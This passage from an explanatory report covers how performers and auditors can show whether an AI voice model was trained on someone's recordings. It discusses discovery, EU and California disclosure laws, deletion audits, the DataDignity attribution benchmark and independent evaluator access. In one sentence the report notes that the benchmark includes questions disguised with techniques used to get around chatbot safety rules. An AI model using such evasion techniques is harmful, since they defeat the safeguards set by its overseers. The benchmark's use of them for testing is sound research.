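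The actor's session recordings would also allow a fairer similarity test. If several networks rate the podcast host's voice as much closer to the actor's than to Greene's, the voice probably came from the actor. Greene's programmes could still have been in the pretraining data, so his lawyers would also need the records of that data.

A list of sources may be the most useful document for the Illinois plaintiffs, who have asked the court to order Google to identify where its voice training data came from. With the list, their lawyers could look up a podcast by title instead of searching hundreds of thousands of hours of speech for seven voices.

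Discovery can only reach records that someone kept, and courts often keep what it produces confidential, so the next performer may have to start again. A request must also go to whoever has the evidence. TikTok hosted the videos that Tsuda complained about, but TikTok said an anonymous uploader had made the voice. If so, the uploader or the company that supplied the cloning tool would have had the training files or reference clip.

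If the parties rely on outside tests instead, a judge may first have to decide whether to admit them. US federal judges consider, among other things, whether a method has a known or potential error rate. California's courts ask whether scientists in the field generally accept a new technique, and Greene's case is now in a California court. Cai and colleagues' speaker-level membership test could face serious objections under either rule because it is new and its false positive rate comes from a small group of speakers.

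### Records that the law now requires

New laws in the European Union and California require developers to publish some information without a lawsuit.

| Law | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | A public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text | 2 August 2026, with extra time for some older systems |
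| California AB 2013 | A public summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 942 | Hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, and a free detector, from providers with over a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 |
| California AB 853 | Large platforms must show users a file's provenance data and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
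| California AB 853 | New cameras, phones and voice recorders must offer to embed provenance data | 1 January 2028 |

The two training summaries describe collections of data rather than the individuals in them. Under the EU's template, a large developer lists the most heavily scraped web domains. From that list, a broadcaster might learn that a company took audio from her station's site, but not whether it took her programmes. California's summary must state, among other things, who the datasets came from, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. Developers don't have to publish a list of files or let a performer search one.

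The EU summary requirement also leaves out many voice models, because it applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a model as small as Alania-2 must be far below that. Its developers would still have to mark its outputs if they offered the service in the EU, because the marking duty has no such threshold. California's AB 2013 has no size threshold either.

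The marks show where a clip came from. California's hidden disclosure must contain the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The law doesn't require the disclosure to identify the person whose voice the clip imitates, but a performer could take the unique identifier to the provider and ask which account made the clip and which reference recording it used.

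From January 2027, AB 853 should help stop platforms from deleting credentials, as some did with test videos. It covers only provenance data in widely used formats, and only where platforms can avoid removing it, so some records will still be lost.

The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would give people in the United States a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It defines a replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as the person. Under that definition, a performer would have to prove that the replica recognisably resembles them and that they did not permit it, but not that a model was trained on their voice or likeness. The bill has not become law, so performers still depend on state laws such as those at issue in the Google and Suno cases.

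A regulator that can demand documents can learn more than the published summaries disclose. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. If a summary names a podcast site that hosts a performer's shows, a regulator could ask for the underlying file list. The performer has no power to demand that list, but in the EU she can ask a company under data protection law whether it holds her personal data.

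### Checking that a developer deleted or excluded data

Similar disputes arise over books, medical records and research that might help someone make a weapon. A developer says it left the data out or has since removed it, and others want to check that claim.

The Illinois plaintiffs want the court to make Google destroy its voice models or retrain them without the plaintiffs' data. If the court agreed, an auditor who checked Google's compliance by testing whether the new model could still imitate the plaintiffs could reach the wrong conclusion. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model retrained without ten speakers could still clone their voices, while the model that had trained on them and then unlearned their voices could not. An auditor using this test would have wrongly concluded that the first model had trained on the speakers' recordings and that the second had not.

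For other kinds of data too, a model's behaviour doesn't establish whether it was trained on a particular source. A model trained without one chemistry textbook may output the same facts because they appear in other books, and a model trained on the textbook may refuse to discuss them. A behavioural test is still the right one when an auditor needs to find out what the model can produce, such as whether anyone can get a weapon recipe from it.

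To check deletion, an auditor can use published takes that the owner chose at random from a set of similar ones, and should test for them both before and after the deletion. Suppose the test has a 1 percent false positive rate. Finding 85 of 100 published takes in the old model and only 1 in the new one is good evidence that the trace is gone. But if the test found only 2 in the old model, finding 1 in the new one is no evidence of deletion, because false positives alone would produce about 1 detection in either model.

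When a developer says it never used the data, the auditor has no earlier model for comparison. Strong detection of a mark planted in the data could disprove the claim, but failure to detect one would hardly confirm it, particularly for pretraining. The auditor then needs records of what the developer collected and filtered out, and some way to check that the model was trained as those records describe.

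### Tracing an answer to its source

Auditors of chatbots may want to know which document an answer came from. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier) tests methods for this on FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 invented Wikipedia-style articles. Because the facts are made up, the researchers know which article supports each answer. Each method takes a question, the model's answer and the articles, and ranks the articles by how well they support the answer.

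The benchmark is designed to stop methods from succeeding on resemblance alone. It includes "anti-documents", which cover the same topic as the right article but lack the facts needed for the answer. These are roughly equivalent to an actor who sounds like Greene but isn't the source of the voice. The benchmark also includes paraphrases, and questions disguised with techniques people use to get around a chatbot's safety rules.

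The best of seven ordinary search methods placed the right article among its first ten results 35.0 percent of the time. A ranking model that the researchers trained for the task, partly on anti-documents, reached 52.2 percent, averaged over nine language models and five kinds of question. It performed best in 41 of the 45 combinations of language model and question type. A second new method, which uses the language model's internal activity and needs no training, usually came second.

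The best method left the right article out of its first ten results almost half the time. Because the facts were invented, the task was also simpler than a real audit, in which dozens of pages may support the same answer. A document that supports an answer did not necessarily cause the model to give it. To show that it did, an auditor would need a counterfactual model, as with influence on a voice.

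### Error rates and independent access

Developers and researchers usually measure the accuracy of their own tests on data they chose. An independent auditor could ask for a blind trial, as forensic laboratories do. Someone else would prepare a set of models, some of them trained on a person's recordings, and the testers would have to identify those. The other models should include some trained on people who sound similar. Showing that the false positive rate is probably below 1 percent takes about 300 independent cases with no false positives, so these trials would need to be much larger than most published experiments on voices.

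Independent testers also need access that the developer can't withdraw when it dislikes the results. Two AI companies recently gave outside evaluators much more access than before. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

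Neither form of access gives a general right to inspect training data. An employee's access could include some training records, depending on which systems the evaluators may open, and whether OpenAI's assessors can see any depends on their scope. These organisations mainly study what models can do, how they work inside and whether they behave safely, and a performer can't ask them to look for her recordings.

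To answer that question, an evaluator would need to search the file lists for every stage of training, including the training data of any other model that generated synthetic speech. They would also need to choose which names and files to look up without telling the developer in advance, and publish how many searches found nothing because the records no longer existed.
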